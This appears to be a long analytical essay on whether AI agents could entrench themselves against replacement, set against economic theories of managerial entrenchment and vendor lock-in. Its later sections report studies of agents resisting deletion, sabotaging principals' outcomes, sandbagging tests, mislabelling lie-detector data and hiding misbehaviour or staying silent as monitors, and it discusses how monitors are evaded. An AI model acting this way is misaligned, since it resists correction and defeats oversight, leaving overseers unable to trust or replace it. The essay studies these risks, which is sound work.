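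Both studies treat entrenchment as a burden on directors who fire someone, such as losing a friend or being embarrassed at having hired badly. That is closer to Shleifer and Vishny's C than to their manager-specific investments. So the studies are good evidence that boards are reluctant to fire executives, but they do not show that executives cause this reluctance by choosing what to build.

Sudden deaths are a cleaner test because the board doesn't choose when they happen. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) studied 152 of them at listed US companies. In the four days around the announcement, share prices fell by an average of 3.4% when the executive was under 59 and rose by 4.4% when the executive was over 65. The rise for older founders was 7.0%. These reactions also predicted the companies' later performance, so investors had some basis for them.

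So shareholders would have preferred someone else in many of these jobs. There is less support for Shleifer and Vishny's explanation, that the company keeps the relationships and saves the pay. Jenter and colleagues found that changes in pay explained little of the price movement, which mainly reflected whether investors expected a better or worse match between executive and company. In the worked example, a replacement would run the assets worse than the incumbent, so when shares rise because investors expect the successor to do better, a lenient board is the more natural explanation.

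Research on what executives invest in bears more directly on the theory, but its findings are mixed. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) found that the longer a chief executive stays, the more the company invests, the less it sells off, and the worse its investments become. The paper attributes this pattern to agency problems. *Firm Diversification and CEO Compensation* (Rose and Shepard, 1997) found that chief executives of companies with two lines of business earned 13% more than those at similar-sized companies with one. The premium could be a reward for entrenchment, but it did not change with tenure, and the paper concluded that more complex companies probably hire abler people.

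Even the findings on investment have another explanation, which Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge. Managers may simply like such projects, without meaning to make themselves hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny find this implausible, since acquiring power takes effort, but admit that it would be extremely difficult to reject because it amounts to saying that managers like whatever they do. Similarly, an AI agent could write in shorthand simply because its training made shorthand likely. Researchers can at least run the same agent on the same task many times and change one condition, which they can't do with a chief executive.

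### What owners can do about it

Shleifer and Vishny's first remedy is to ration capital. Head offices often give each division a fixed budget and reject projects that would earn only slightly more than the cost of capital. This slows managers down, so the company can see how they perform before they invest more. It also spares head office from arguing about every project with a manager who controls the data, though the company loses some good projects. The freight company could limit how much new software the agent may build in a quarter, however good each proposal looks.

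Companies do require high returns on new projects, though perhaps for reasons other than limiting entrenchment. In *Why do firms use high discount rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) surveyed finance chiefs and found that their companies required returns averaging twice the cost of capital. Companies with plenty of money but too few qualified managers appeared to be waiting for better projects. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2023) attribute changes in the gap between required returns and the cost of capital to market power and risk. Rationing could still limit entrenchment at companies that adopted it for one of these reasons, but its popularity is weak evidence of that effect.

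The second remedy is to appoint a chief executive whose selfish aims would lead to good investments anyway. A railroad with too much cash, for example, needs someone more committed to shareholders than to railroads. For an AI agent, this means choosing an aligned one, which may be hard, since Pistillo and colleagues report alignment tests that failed to detect deliberately misaligned models.

The third is to make losing the job less painful. A board can shield the chief executive from some competition or promise generous severance pay, so that he is less tempted to build things only he can run. Shleifer and Vishny take the idea from DeAngelo and DeAngelo, who offered it as a conjecture. This works only on someone who minds being replaced, so an AI version of severance would not deter an agent that entrenches itself out of habit.

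## The view that selection is enough, without intent

On the third view of AI entrenchment, selection can entrench AI agents even if none of them is trying to stay. Agents differ in their habits, and some habits make them harder to drop. If companies mostly drop the agents that are easy to drop, then after a few years most of the agents still at work will be hard to drop, even though nobody designed them that way.

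Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates the point with two imaginary AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other tightly woven into daily operations. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second is more likely to last. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an AI spread at people's expense. Such behavior doesn't require intent, just as a liver fluke needs none to make an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow can eat the ant. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also calls it selfish when AIs help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because people then have less control over what goes on inside them.

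### Eight reviews

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, some variants must survive or spread more than others, and later individuals must resemble earlier ones. AI agents vary because companies use different models and give them different instructions. Some agents survive longer than others because companies renew some and cancel others. The third condition is less obviously met, since a new model may have little in common with the model it replaces.

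Much of the selection that shapes an AI happens in training, where the developer rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like them. Deployment-time selection happens afterwards, when systems or behaviors become more common because people keep, copy or expand them. It can spread a habit that no training run rewarded.

Suppose 2,000 freight companies each have one scheduling agent. Half of the agents are tidy, with documented code and standard tables. The other half are tangled, with notes in a private shorthand. Both kinds produce equally good schedules. Each company reviews its agent every quarter. Companies drop tidy agents in 30% of these reviews but tangled ones in only 10%, because tangled agents are harder to remove.

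| Reviews so far | Tidy agents left | Tangled agents left | Tangled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 700 | 900 | 56% |
| 2 | 490 | 810 | 62% |
| 4 | 240 | 656 | 73% |
| 8 | 58 | 430 | 88% |

After two years, tangled agents make up about 88% of the survivors, although their number has fallen by more than half. If every company that drops an agent installs a copy of one still in use elsewhere, the share is still 88%, but the number of tangled agents rises from 1,000 to about 1,760. A rare habit takes longer to spread. If only 1% of the agents had been tangled at the start, the share would be 7% after eight reviews (two years) and 61% after twenty (five years).

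In this example, companies don't like tangled agents and the agents haven't been scheming to stay, though someone who surveyed the surviving agents might conclude that one or the other was true. The survey also couldn't rule out a harmless explanation, because the table would look the same if companies kept the tangled agents for their better schedules. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to find out why companies dropped the others.

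People can also abandon a product that is hard to remove if its quality is poor. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by stopping users from removing it and requiring it for certain websites. Users still abandoned it as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with newer sites, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. The tangled agents would likewise be removed less often only while their schedules were good enough.

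### How a habit outlives the agent

One generation of AI systems can resemble the last without reproduction. Hendrycks points out that developers who train an AI from scratch still reuse datasets, designs and training environments that worked before. If the freight agent's code and reports end up in a later model's training data, that model may pick up the shorthand.

Companies also copy the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. *DarwinX* (2026) describes a method for evolving harnesses and observes that developers replace base models far more often than they rewrite harnesses. In one experiment, a harness selected on an OpenAI model ran unchanged on an Anthropic one. A behavior that comes from the harness could therefore persist even after the model is replaced.

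Memory is a third way for habits to carry over, as when a new scheduling agent reads its predecessor's notes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian inheritance, because later models or agents receive what earlier ones learned. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the example of a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler on X because the trait spread by imitation. It adds that ambitious long-term goals are better suited to spreading this way, because an instance with such a goal would gain from recruiting other instances, whereas one that cares only about its current task has little reason to write its aims into shared notes.

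People's expectations can have the same effect even when no file is transferred. Dispatchers who have learned to read the shorthand may ask the next agent to use it, and some users become attached to a particular model.

### Motives that get themselves selected

Selection can begin without intent and still produce a system that acts as if it wanted to stay. The behavioral selection model explains how. It treats a trained AI as a bundle of motivations, each of which gains or loses influence according to the actions it prompts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the model to compare motivations by placing them on a causal graph. In simplified form, the graph is a chain in which each item helps to cause the next:

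actions in training → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

Selection favors a motivation if the actions it causes give it influence in deployment. An AI that wants reward will do what earns reward, so its motivation survives training. An AI that wants to be deployed will also do what earns reward, because earning reward leads to deployment. So will an AI that wants a later result of deployment, such as power in ten years. An AI with a collection of narrow habits, such as writing down the expected answers to a programming test instead of solving the problem, can score just as well. These AIs behave much the same in training, so a developer can't tell them apart by their scores.

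Developers also inspect an AI before releasing it, and what they notice affects whether they deploy it. This adds a second path to the graph, along which some motivations are more likely than others to lead to deployment.

| | Reward-seeker | Deployment influence-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants | High reward on the current task | To be the system doing the work | A long-term goal, with deployment as a means |
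| Usual time horizon | The current task | The deployment | Years or decades |
| If it can get high reward by revealing its misalignment | Takes the reward | Keeps its cover | Keeps its cover |
| If it monitors a copy of itself that misbehaves | Probably reports it, since that earns reward | May stay quiet, since a report could end its own deployment | May stay quiet, since both share a goal |

The influence-seeker is the closest of these to Shleifer and Vishny's manager, because it wants to be deployed much as the manager wants his job. Under the behavioral selection model, an AI might come to want this because wanting to be selected makes it more likely to be selected. Redwood Research suggests that an influence-seeker could start out as a schemer. Training never draws on a schemer's reasons for wanting deployment, so those reasons might fade and leave only the desire to be deployed.

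These are idealized types, and real systems would probably mix them. Redwood Research thinks it is far from certain that any of them will arise, since some training methods may let an aligned AI score almost as well. If an AI does turn out to be a reward-seeker, developers have a fair chance of noticing, but their response could make matters worse.

### Removing the misalignment that shows

Developers can test for a reward-seeker by truthfully offering the AI control over its own training in a sealed environment and watching whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so even if it knows that developers will then probably not release it. An influence-seeker should decline, as an aligned AI would.

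In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate agents, 70 are aligned, 25 are reward-seekers that fail the test, and 5 are influence-seekers that pass it. If the developer discards every agent that fails, 75 remain and the misaligned share falls from 30% to about 7%, but the five misaligned agents left are the ones the test can't detect. If the developer instead retrains the 25 that failed, and 15 become aligned while 10 only learn to pass, all 100 agents pass and 15 of them are misaligned.

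Redwood Research fears the second outcome. Training against the warning signs might teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve honest tests, or turn it into an influence-seeker or a schemer. Each round of corrections would remove visible misalignment and leave the kind that is hardest to dislodge. Keeping some tests out of training helps but isn't enough, because other changes to the training can still make an AI more inclined to game tests or avoid notice. If developers kept their tests reliable but their methods still produced misaligned AIs, the AIs would keep failing the tests. The developers would then have to release a system they knew to be misaligned, train against the evidence, or fall behind their competitors. With enough pressure to delegate, training against the evidence could look like the reasonable choice.

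Some experimental evidence supports the idea that correcting a model can teach it to hide misbehavior. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping it. This is far from showing that correction makes a model want to stay in use. Redwood Research calls its own analysis inherently speculative.

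### How much detection is enough

If some misaligned systems always get past safeguards, it matters whether they then become more common. Mohseni (2026) derives a condition under which they do in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In the paper, mutualism is a relationship that leaves both people and AI better off than they would be without each other, and an AI's alignment is the weight it puts on people's welfare relative to its own goal.

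In Mohseni's selection model, an aligned variant leaves people a share x of the available resources and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors detect it with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σq. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

σq < x,

that is, when the expected sanction is smaller than the cost of caring about people. Sanctions include retirement by a developer and the loss of customers, as well as penalties from an official monitor.

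If the chance of detection is 0.4, the fraction removed is 0.5 and the share that caring variants leave to people is 0.1, then the expected sanction on misaligned variants is 0.2. That is twice the share that caring variants give up, so misaligned variants die out however common they are at the start.

This changes if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, as they would if freight agents audited one another. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors detect nothing. If z is the misaligned share and q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned, then the actual chance is q₀(1 − z), and there is a tipping point at

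z† = 1 − x/(σq₀).

With the same numbers, misalignment takes over only if more than half of the agents are misaligned. When 40% are misaligned, a misaligned agent loses 12% of its resources on average, more than the 10% that an aligned one gives away, so misalignment declines. When 60% are misaligned, the average loss is only 8%, so misalignment takes over.

Self-entrenchment would lower the tipping point, because a company that can't do without an agent will hesitate to punish it. If that hesitation cut the fraction removed from 0.5 to 0.3, the tipping point would fall from a half to a sixth. If the fraction removed fell to 0.25, the tipping point would reach zero, and misaligned agents would spread from any starting share.

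Mohseni also simulates a future in which AI grows steadily more capable and less dependent on people, while detection gets worse. With a fixed mix of AI variants, people become worse off than they were before AI about 75% of the way along this path. With slow selection among the variants, this happens 68% of the way along, and with fast selection, 29%. Mohseni chose the path for illustration, so these figures show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

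The result depends on the assumption that variants that keep more for themselves spread faster, which may be wrong for products that people choose. A scheduling agent that kept all the benefits for itself would soon have no customers. Mohseni's definition allows for this by counting departing customers as a sanction, but the size of that sanction in any real market is an open question. It may be very large where customers notice bad service and can easily leave.

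### Whether developers are breeding AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but consider them a bare minimum. The more that intelligent planning directs an evolutionary process, they argue, the less it resembles the blind selection that produces selfish creatures. Developers borrow improvements from rivals, make large leaps, and sometimes replace whole designs. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders can select for docility and obedience. They agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

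Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. The essay answers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who doubt that domestication offers much protection. They point out that a developer may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or for getting past filters. They also argue that any imperfect control favors systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry replies that platform owners are still human breeders with human aims, so the resulting harm is like the harm from cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive.

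Boudry and Friederich have a good case against expecting AIs to develop a drive for dominance, but self-entrenchment requires much less. A manager who cancels whichever agents are easiest to cancel is choosing deliberately, but still ends up mostly with agents that are hard to cancel. Like breeders, companies can select only for traits they notice and care about, and few check how hard an agent will be to remove until they try to remove it.

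Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion for AIs that design their own successors. In this model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get. If fooling the human evaluators adds to the score an AI earns through real ability, selection favors both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgment. The freight company could similarly judge its agent on delivery records that the agent can't edit.

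Selection can also favor alignment. Lo and Zhao note that AIs with the same weights and infrastructure can fail together and then need people to restore them. If people restore the AIs that have helped them, being helpful works as a kind of insurance. This works only if people can tell which AIs have helped them, and it stops working once AIs can recover without help. Entrenchment could also weaken it, since after an outage the freight company would first restore the agent it can't do without, whether or not that agent had served it well.

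Wholesale replacement is a better defense than good intentions. The Price equation, which Harris uses for biological evolution, shows how it works. Let z be 1 for a tangled agent and 0 for a tidy one, let f be an agent's chance of surviving a review, and let f̄ be the average chance. The change in the tangled share is

Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z),

where Cov is the covariance, z′ is the value of z after any update, and E is the average over the survivors. The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect inheritance. At the first review selection adds 6.25 percentage points. An update that made one in nine of the surviving tangled agents tidy would take away exactly as much, and the share would return to a half.

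Large changes between generations don't by themselves prevent selection. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level even when an AI's descendants can be almost nothing like it. The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Without any such copying, fitness can go up or down.

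So the objection depends on how many of the old agents' habits survive replacement. If the freight companies threw out everything after every second review and started again with an even mix, the tangled share would never pass 62%. If half of the new agents took over the old ones' habits, through notes or a copied harness, the share would peak at about 72% in each cycle. *DarwinX* leaves open how much of a harness survives a change of model, but says the experiment to measure this would be cheap.

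## The view that AI systems are too easy to replace

The fourth view is that companies replace AI systems too often and too cheaply for any to become entrenched. Developers retire each model after a year or so, rival models are plentiful, and AI now does much of the work of moving from one to another. Skeptics who hold this view can accept the theories behind the other three but deny that their conditions are met. A seller can't charge much of a premium when customers can switch cheaply. An agent gains nothing from using a private shorthand if its successor can read it just as well, and tangled agents can't accumulate if someone keeps removing them all.

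### About a year in service

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of retirement dates, shows how soon a model can be retired. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 each lasted 12 months from the dates in their names, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, about 16 months after releasing it. The freight company's agent has three years of notes, so it has probably run on about three different models.

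These retirements are the best evidence for the skeptics, because the developer withdraws the model from nearly every customer at once, though OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep an old one. The operations director may not dare to switch off the model behind her agent, but the developer will. Public pressure might delay a retirement, as when users objected to losing GPT-4o, but one freight company's dependence won't. Even a model that wanted to stay in use, which many skeptics doubt, would have only a year or so to make itself indispensable. But that may be long enough, since in Oberman's example building reliance was worthwhile in sessions of only sixteen rounds.

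In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happens to software when a model it uses is shut down. The study used code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that projects made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date. Some of the projects were not in active use, but about 40% of the late changes were repairs. Most of the changes were small.

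| How the software uses the model | Share of projects | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets it use tools or act as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Has it draw on stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Runs a version with extra training for the task | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The line counts measure the work of getting the software running again. Checking whether the new model behaves differently is a separate task, and few projects seem to have done it. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes on these changes mention a test suite.

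Larger businesses can test replacements more carefully and still switch. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-center staff. They tested eleven candidates for accuracy, style, speed and how often they declined to answer. The main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was cheaper and more accurate than the old model, and needed only a few extra examples in the instructions Verint had written for Claude. Verint's system answers questions from documents, so graders can usually tell whether an answer is right. It is harder to say whether one scheduling agent is better than another, especially when only one of them has three years of notes.

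### What customers do when they can choose

Many companies already use several models. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, shows that the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rose from 68% to 81%. The same figures appear in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of 100 executives at large companies. The firm invests in OpenAI, and the sample wasn't random.

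The survey counted models in testing as well as those in regular use. 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production, but over 63% did when testing is included. Wang and colleagues also report that switching costs are rising, and that some companies keep older OpenAI models because they work well enough. Software vendors' data also suggest that using several systems is common. In Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, around 70% of teams ran three or more models, and most of Okta's enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026.

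Companies that use several AI models may still depend on one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined records of what firms bought through Microsoft's cloud service, where most of the popular models were OpenAI's. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of these firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, so they seem to have been experimenting with other models more than keeping a substitute ready.

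Demirer and colleagues found much faster turnover on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In December 2025, its ten leading models accounted for around 60% of use, and none had been on the market that February. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and many of its customers are startups, so turnover is probably slower elsewhere.

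Even on OpenRouter, people often moved between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's leading models lost very little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users quickly without visibly taking them from rivals. Kim found a similar pattern when developers retired models. Where programmers named the replacement, about 70% stayed with the developer that had retired their model, 16% added a second developer's model, and only 8% left that developer.

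Economists don't yet have a good estimate of how readily customers switch models when prices change. Demirer and colleagues calculate that a 1% price cut raises use by about 1.1%, but their estimate comes from comparing companies that host the same open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss differences in quality, or that customers may distrust the cheaper models. The expense and effort of switching could also be part of the reason.

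Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models on December 3, 2026 and checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

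A company that downloads one of these models gives up a few months of progress, and no seller can then take the model away. But if the model turns out to be misaligned, no developer can retire it either, so the company would have to notice the problem and act on it alone.

### Using AI to switch

AI is also making it faster and cheaper to rebuild software around a new system. *SDAD* (2026) summarizes a study at Google in which three developers used a language model for 39 migrations, which are large conversions of existing code. The model wrote about three quarters of the 595 code changes, and the developers reported that the work took roughly half as long as before. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent carried out small migrations that took about five minutes and cost $4.19 on average.

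Checking the new code then takes up more of the total time, just as the dispatcher's approval did once route planning became fast. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a conversion of 5,359 files in which developers accepted about 87% of the AI's code unchanged, but human review was still the main bottleneck. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) reports that AI produced changes much faster than the teams responsible for the code could absorb them. Bloomberg's engineers also found that the AI often needed records of how the software behaved in use, as well as the source code. AI could probably cut the freight company's switching cost considerably, but the staff would still have to check a replacement for code that none of them had ever read.

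The AI that does the work may also steer the customer toward its own developer's models. OpenAI advises customers to have its coding agent, Codex, move their software to the recommended replacement, which is usually another OpenAI model. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes carried a tag crediting an AI assistant as co-author. A customer could easily follow OpenAI's advice without trying a rival's model, though this doesn't show that coding agents favor their developers' models.

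### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a broader reason to doubt that people will lose control of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations must change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Safety concerns and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that businesses have commercial reasons to keep their systems under control.

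A trial on minor tasks catches only faults that make the results look poor. The freight agent's padded delivery times would make its results look good, and the company might give it more authority because of them. Some organizations also adopt AI quickly. Claude's share of Anthropic's research has risen rapidly, for example, although AI developers are not typical.

Slow adoption can also make a technology harder to give up. A factory owner who had spent years rebuilding around electric motors couldn't easily go back to steam. If companies must reorganize before they benefit from AI, they will have to reorganize again to do without it.

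### Leaving AI altogether

Even if the freight company can change models cheaply, it may not be able to give up AI cheaply.

Suppose the agent costs $60,000 a year and moving to an equally priced rival would cost $20,000. Going back to dispatchers would cost $300,000 in hiring, training and new software, and then $200,000 a year. Over four years, changing models is worthwhile if it removes a fault that costs the company more than $5,000 a year. If every available model has the same fault, going back to dispatchers is worthwhile only if the fault costs more than $215,000 a year.

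Of that $215,000, $140,000 is what the company saves each year by using AI instead of people, which is a good reason to keep using AI, not a sign of entrenchment. The other $75,000 is the cost of going back to people, spread over four years, and it will probably grow the longer the dispatchers are gone. The skeptics are right that a visible fault in one model need not last long. But a fault that all the models share could do more than forty times as much damage before the company had reason to give up AI.

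### When the successor has the same fault

Suppose the agent's habit of turning down awkward loads costs the company $20,000 a year, and the company thinks there is a probability s that the next model will do the same. Switching models costs $20,000 and saves an expected $80,000 × (1 − s) over four years, so switching is worthwhile only if s is less than three quarters.

The successor may have the same fault because the fault comes from the company. If the company judges every scheduling agent by its on-time percentage, each new one has the same incentive to pad its delivery times. Models from rival developers can also have the same weaknesses, because the developers' methods and training text overlap. One source of this overlap is distillation, which Demirer and colleagues mention, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one.

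A model can even pick up traits that nobody can see in its training material. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. Removing suspicious text from the training data may therefore not stop a fault from spreading. A replacement built on a different base model should be less exposed to this problem.

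Most of the projects in Kim's study moved to another model from the same developer, which is more likely than another developer's model to share a base or training data with the old one. The developer may have found and fixed the fault by then, so staying with the same developer isn't always a mistake. But a company that suspects its model is misaligned has good reason to include another developer's model in its tests.

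The way a company chooses a replacement can also preserve the old system's faults. Casey and colleagues used the old model as their benchmark for acceptable quality, which saved time and was reasonable for a system that worked well. They also checked answers against source documents, so a candidate couldn't succeed just by repeating the old model's mistakes. If the freight company instead chose the model whose schedules looked most like the old agent's, it would favor models that also turn down awkward loads.

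## What would tell self-entrenchment apart from vendor lock-in

If the freight company still uses the same agent in five years, the seller may have locked the company in, the agent may have entrenched itself, or the agent may simply be good at scheduling. Keeping the agent is consistent with all three explanations, but the four views make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

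| What changes or what to check | Vendor lock-in | Entrenched manager | Selection without intent | Easy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller replaces the model with its own newer one | The agent doesn't obstruct | The agent obstructs | The agent doesn't obstruct, but its habits may survive | The change is smooth |
| The company runs an open-weight model itself | Dependence falls | Dependence still grows | Dependence still grows | There is little dependence |
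| The law requires data export and limits prices | Dependence falls | Much of it may remain | Much of it may remain | There is little to reduce |
| Who makes investments that suit only one system | The customer and the seller | The agent | The agent, out of habit | Few such investments last |
| The agent's own future is at stake | Its conduct stays the same | It entrenches itself more | Its conduct stays the same | Any change matters little |
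| Someone is watching the agent | Its conduct stays the same | It entrenches itself less | Its conduct stays the same | Any change matters little |

### When the seller wants the old model gone

A seller that retires a model usually wants its customers to move to the new one. If the freight agent warned the operations director against its own seller's upgrade, or left out notes that the new model needed, vendor lock-in could not easily explain this, because the seller would be encouraging the upgrade. Such upgrades are common, so there are many chances to look for this behavior. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), 66% of enterprise teams upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier within a year, while only 11% changed suppliers.

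A smooth upgrade is weaker evidence of vendor lock-in, since an agent might welcome a successor that it expects to share its goals. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) asked models, identified by their real names, whether a newer or rival model should replace them. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed Google's own Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, despite Claude's stronger test results. That pattern would suit a seller, so it fits vendor lock-in, but it also fits a model that treats its developer's next model as a continuation of itself. The study couldn't establish whether the preference came from what the model had learned about product families or from deliberate tuning.

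An upgrade can also preserve the old model's faults even when nothing obstructs the upgrade. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which leading models took over work where an earlier model had cheated. They handled 81% of these takeovers properly, compared with 97% of the same tasks when they worked from the start. They failed 56 of the 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code. Often the new model had pointed out that the cheat was wrong and then kept it. Anyone who uses an upgrade as a test should therefore record what the old model did before the handover separately from what remained afterward.

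### When no seller profits

If the freight company ran an open-weight model itself and came to depend on it as fast as on a rented one, a seller's profit motive couldn't explain the dependence. The agent might not be the cause either, because dispatchers would still leave and the remaining staff would still get used to one system's quirks. To show that the agent had entrenched itself, the company would have to trace the dependence to something the agent had built, reported or recommended.

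The developer of a free model may sell other products that the model could favor. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models writing code choose their own developer's cloud services when other companies' services would also work. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny favored IBM's services by a small but statistically significant margin, even though the researchers ran it locally. A company using a free model would need to check for this kind of bias before ruling out a commercial motive.

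Laws on data export and prices offer a similar test for rented models. A price limit reduces what a seller can gain by making it hard to leave, though it doesn't make leaving easier. Export rules give the customer its records back. Some coding tools can already transfer records. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex can import a user's past sessions and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. Customers sometimes leave when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). If the freight company had all its records and a cheaper offer but still could not leave because no other model understood the agent's shorthand, the seller's terms would no longer be the obstacle.

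Lower prices alone don't reliably distinguish self-entrenchment from vendor lock-in. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that switching can become harder even as models get cheaper, because agents' stored memory is costly to export. A fault can also persist for years without the agent protecting itself, because, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues, a customer who finds a fault but can't leave has little power to make the seller fix it.

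### What the agent builds and what it protects

In the usual account of lock-in, people decide which investments to make, but AI agents now make some of these decisions while writing code. Catal and colleagues compared models from companies that sell cloud services with models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties to those services. When writing single pieces of code, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 19 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did. When it worked as an agent on a ten-file project, the gap was 39 points. If it used Google's services in the first file, it used them about 90% of the time in later files whose tasks didn't require them.

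Catal and colleagues caution that these choices are not evidence of intent. The choices also tie the customer to Google more than to Gemini, because a rival's model can maintain code that uses Google's services.

Researchers can look for a motive by changing what the agent stands to lose. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 15 models in simulated workplaces and gave them decisions about themselves. Agents blocked the outcome their principal needed in 24% of episodes when that outcome would permanently delete them, and in 12% when it would only restrict them.

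Some of the scenarios came in pairs that posed the same decision with different consequences for the agent. In one pair, the agent labeled transcripts that would train a lie detector. It passed off deceptive transcripts as honest in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In another pair, agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Neither a fixed habit nor a product simply doing its job would produce these gaps.

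Other pairs show that concern for the work can easily look like self-preservation. Agents resisted deleting their own memory in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. They also protected an ordinary tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves. Role-swap experiments, in which a model judges the same upgrade as incumbent and as successor, can also separate an agent's interest from the merits of the decision.

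Testing whether the agent behaves differently when watched is less informative. An agent that entrenches itself strategically should do so less when it expects someone to check, while one acting out of habit should continue. Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents an outside reviewer would receive the full log had no significant effect on how often they blocked the outcome. This could mean that the agents weren't acting strategically, or that they already assumed someone was watching. Two of the models described the situation as a probable test in their written reasoning in at least 95% of the episodes examined.

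### A good agent is also costly to lose

Usefulness can confound all of these tests. The freight agent might advise against an upgrade because the new model is worse at scheduling. Even after a new law makes leaving easy, the company might stay because it is happy with the service. The agent might write most of the software because its code is good and cheap, and it might resist deletion because its work would otherwise go undone. If it behaves differently under observation, it might only be working more carefully because someone will check.

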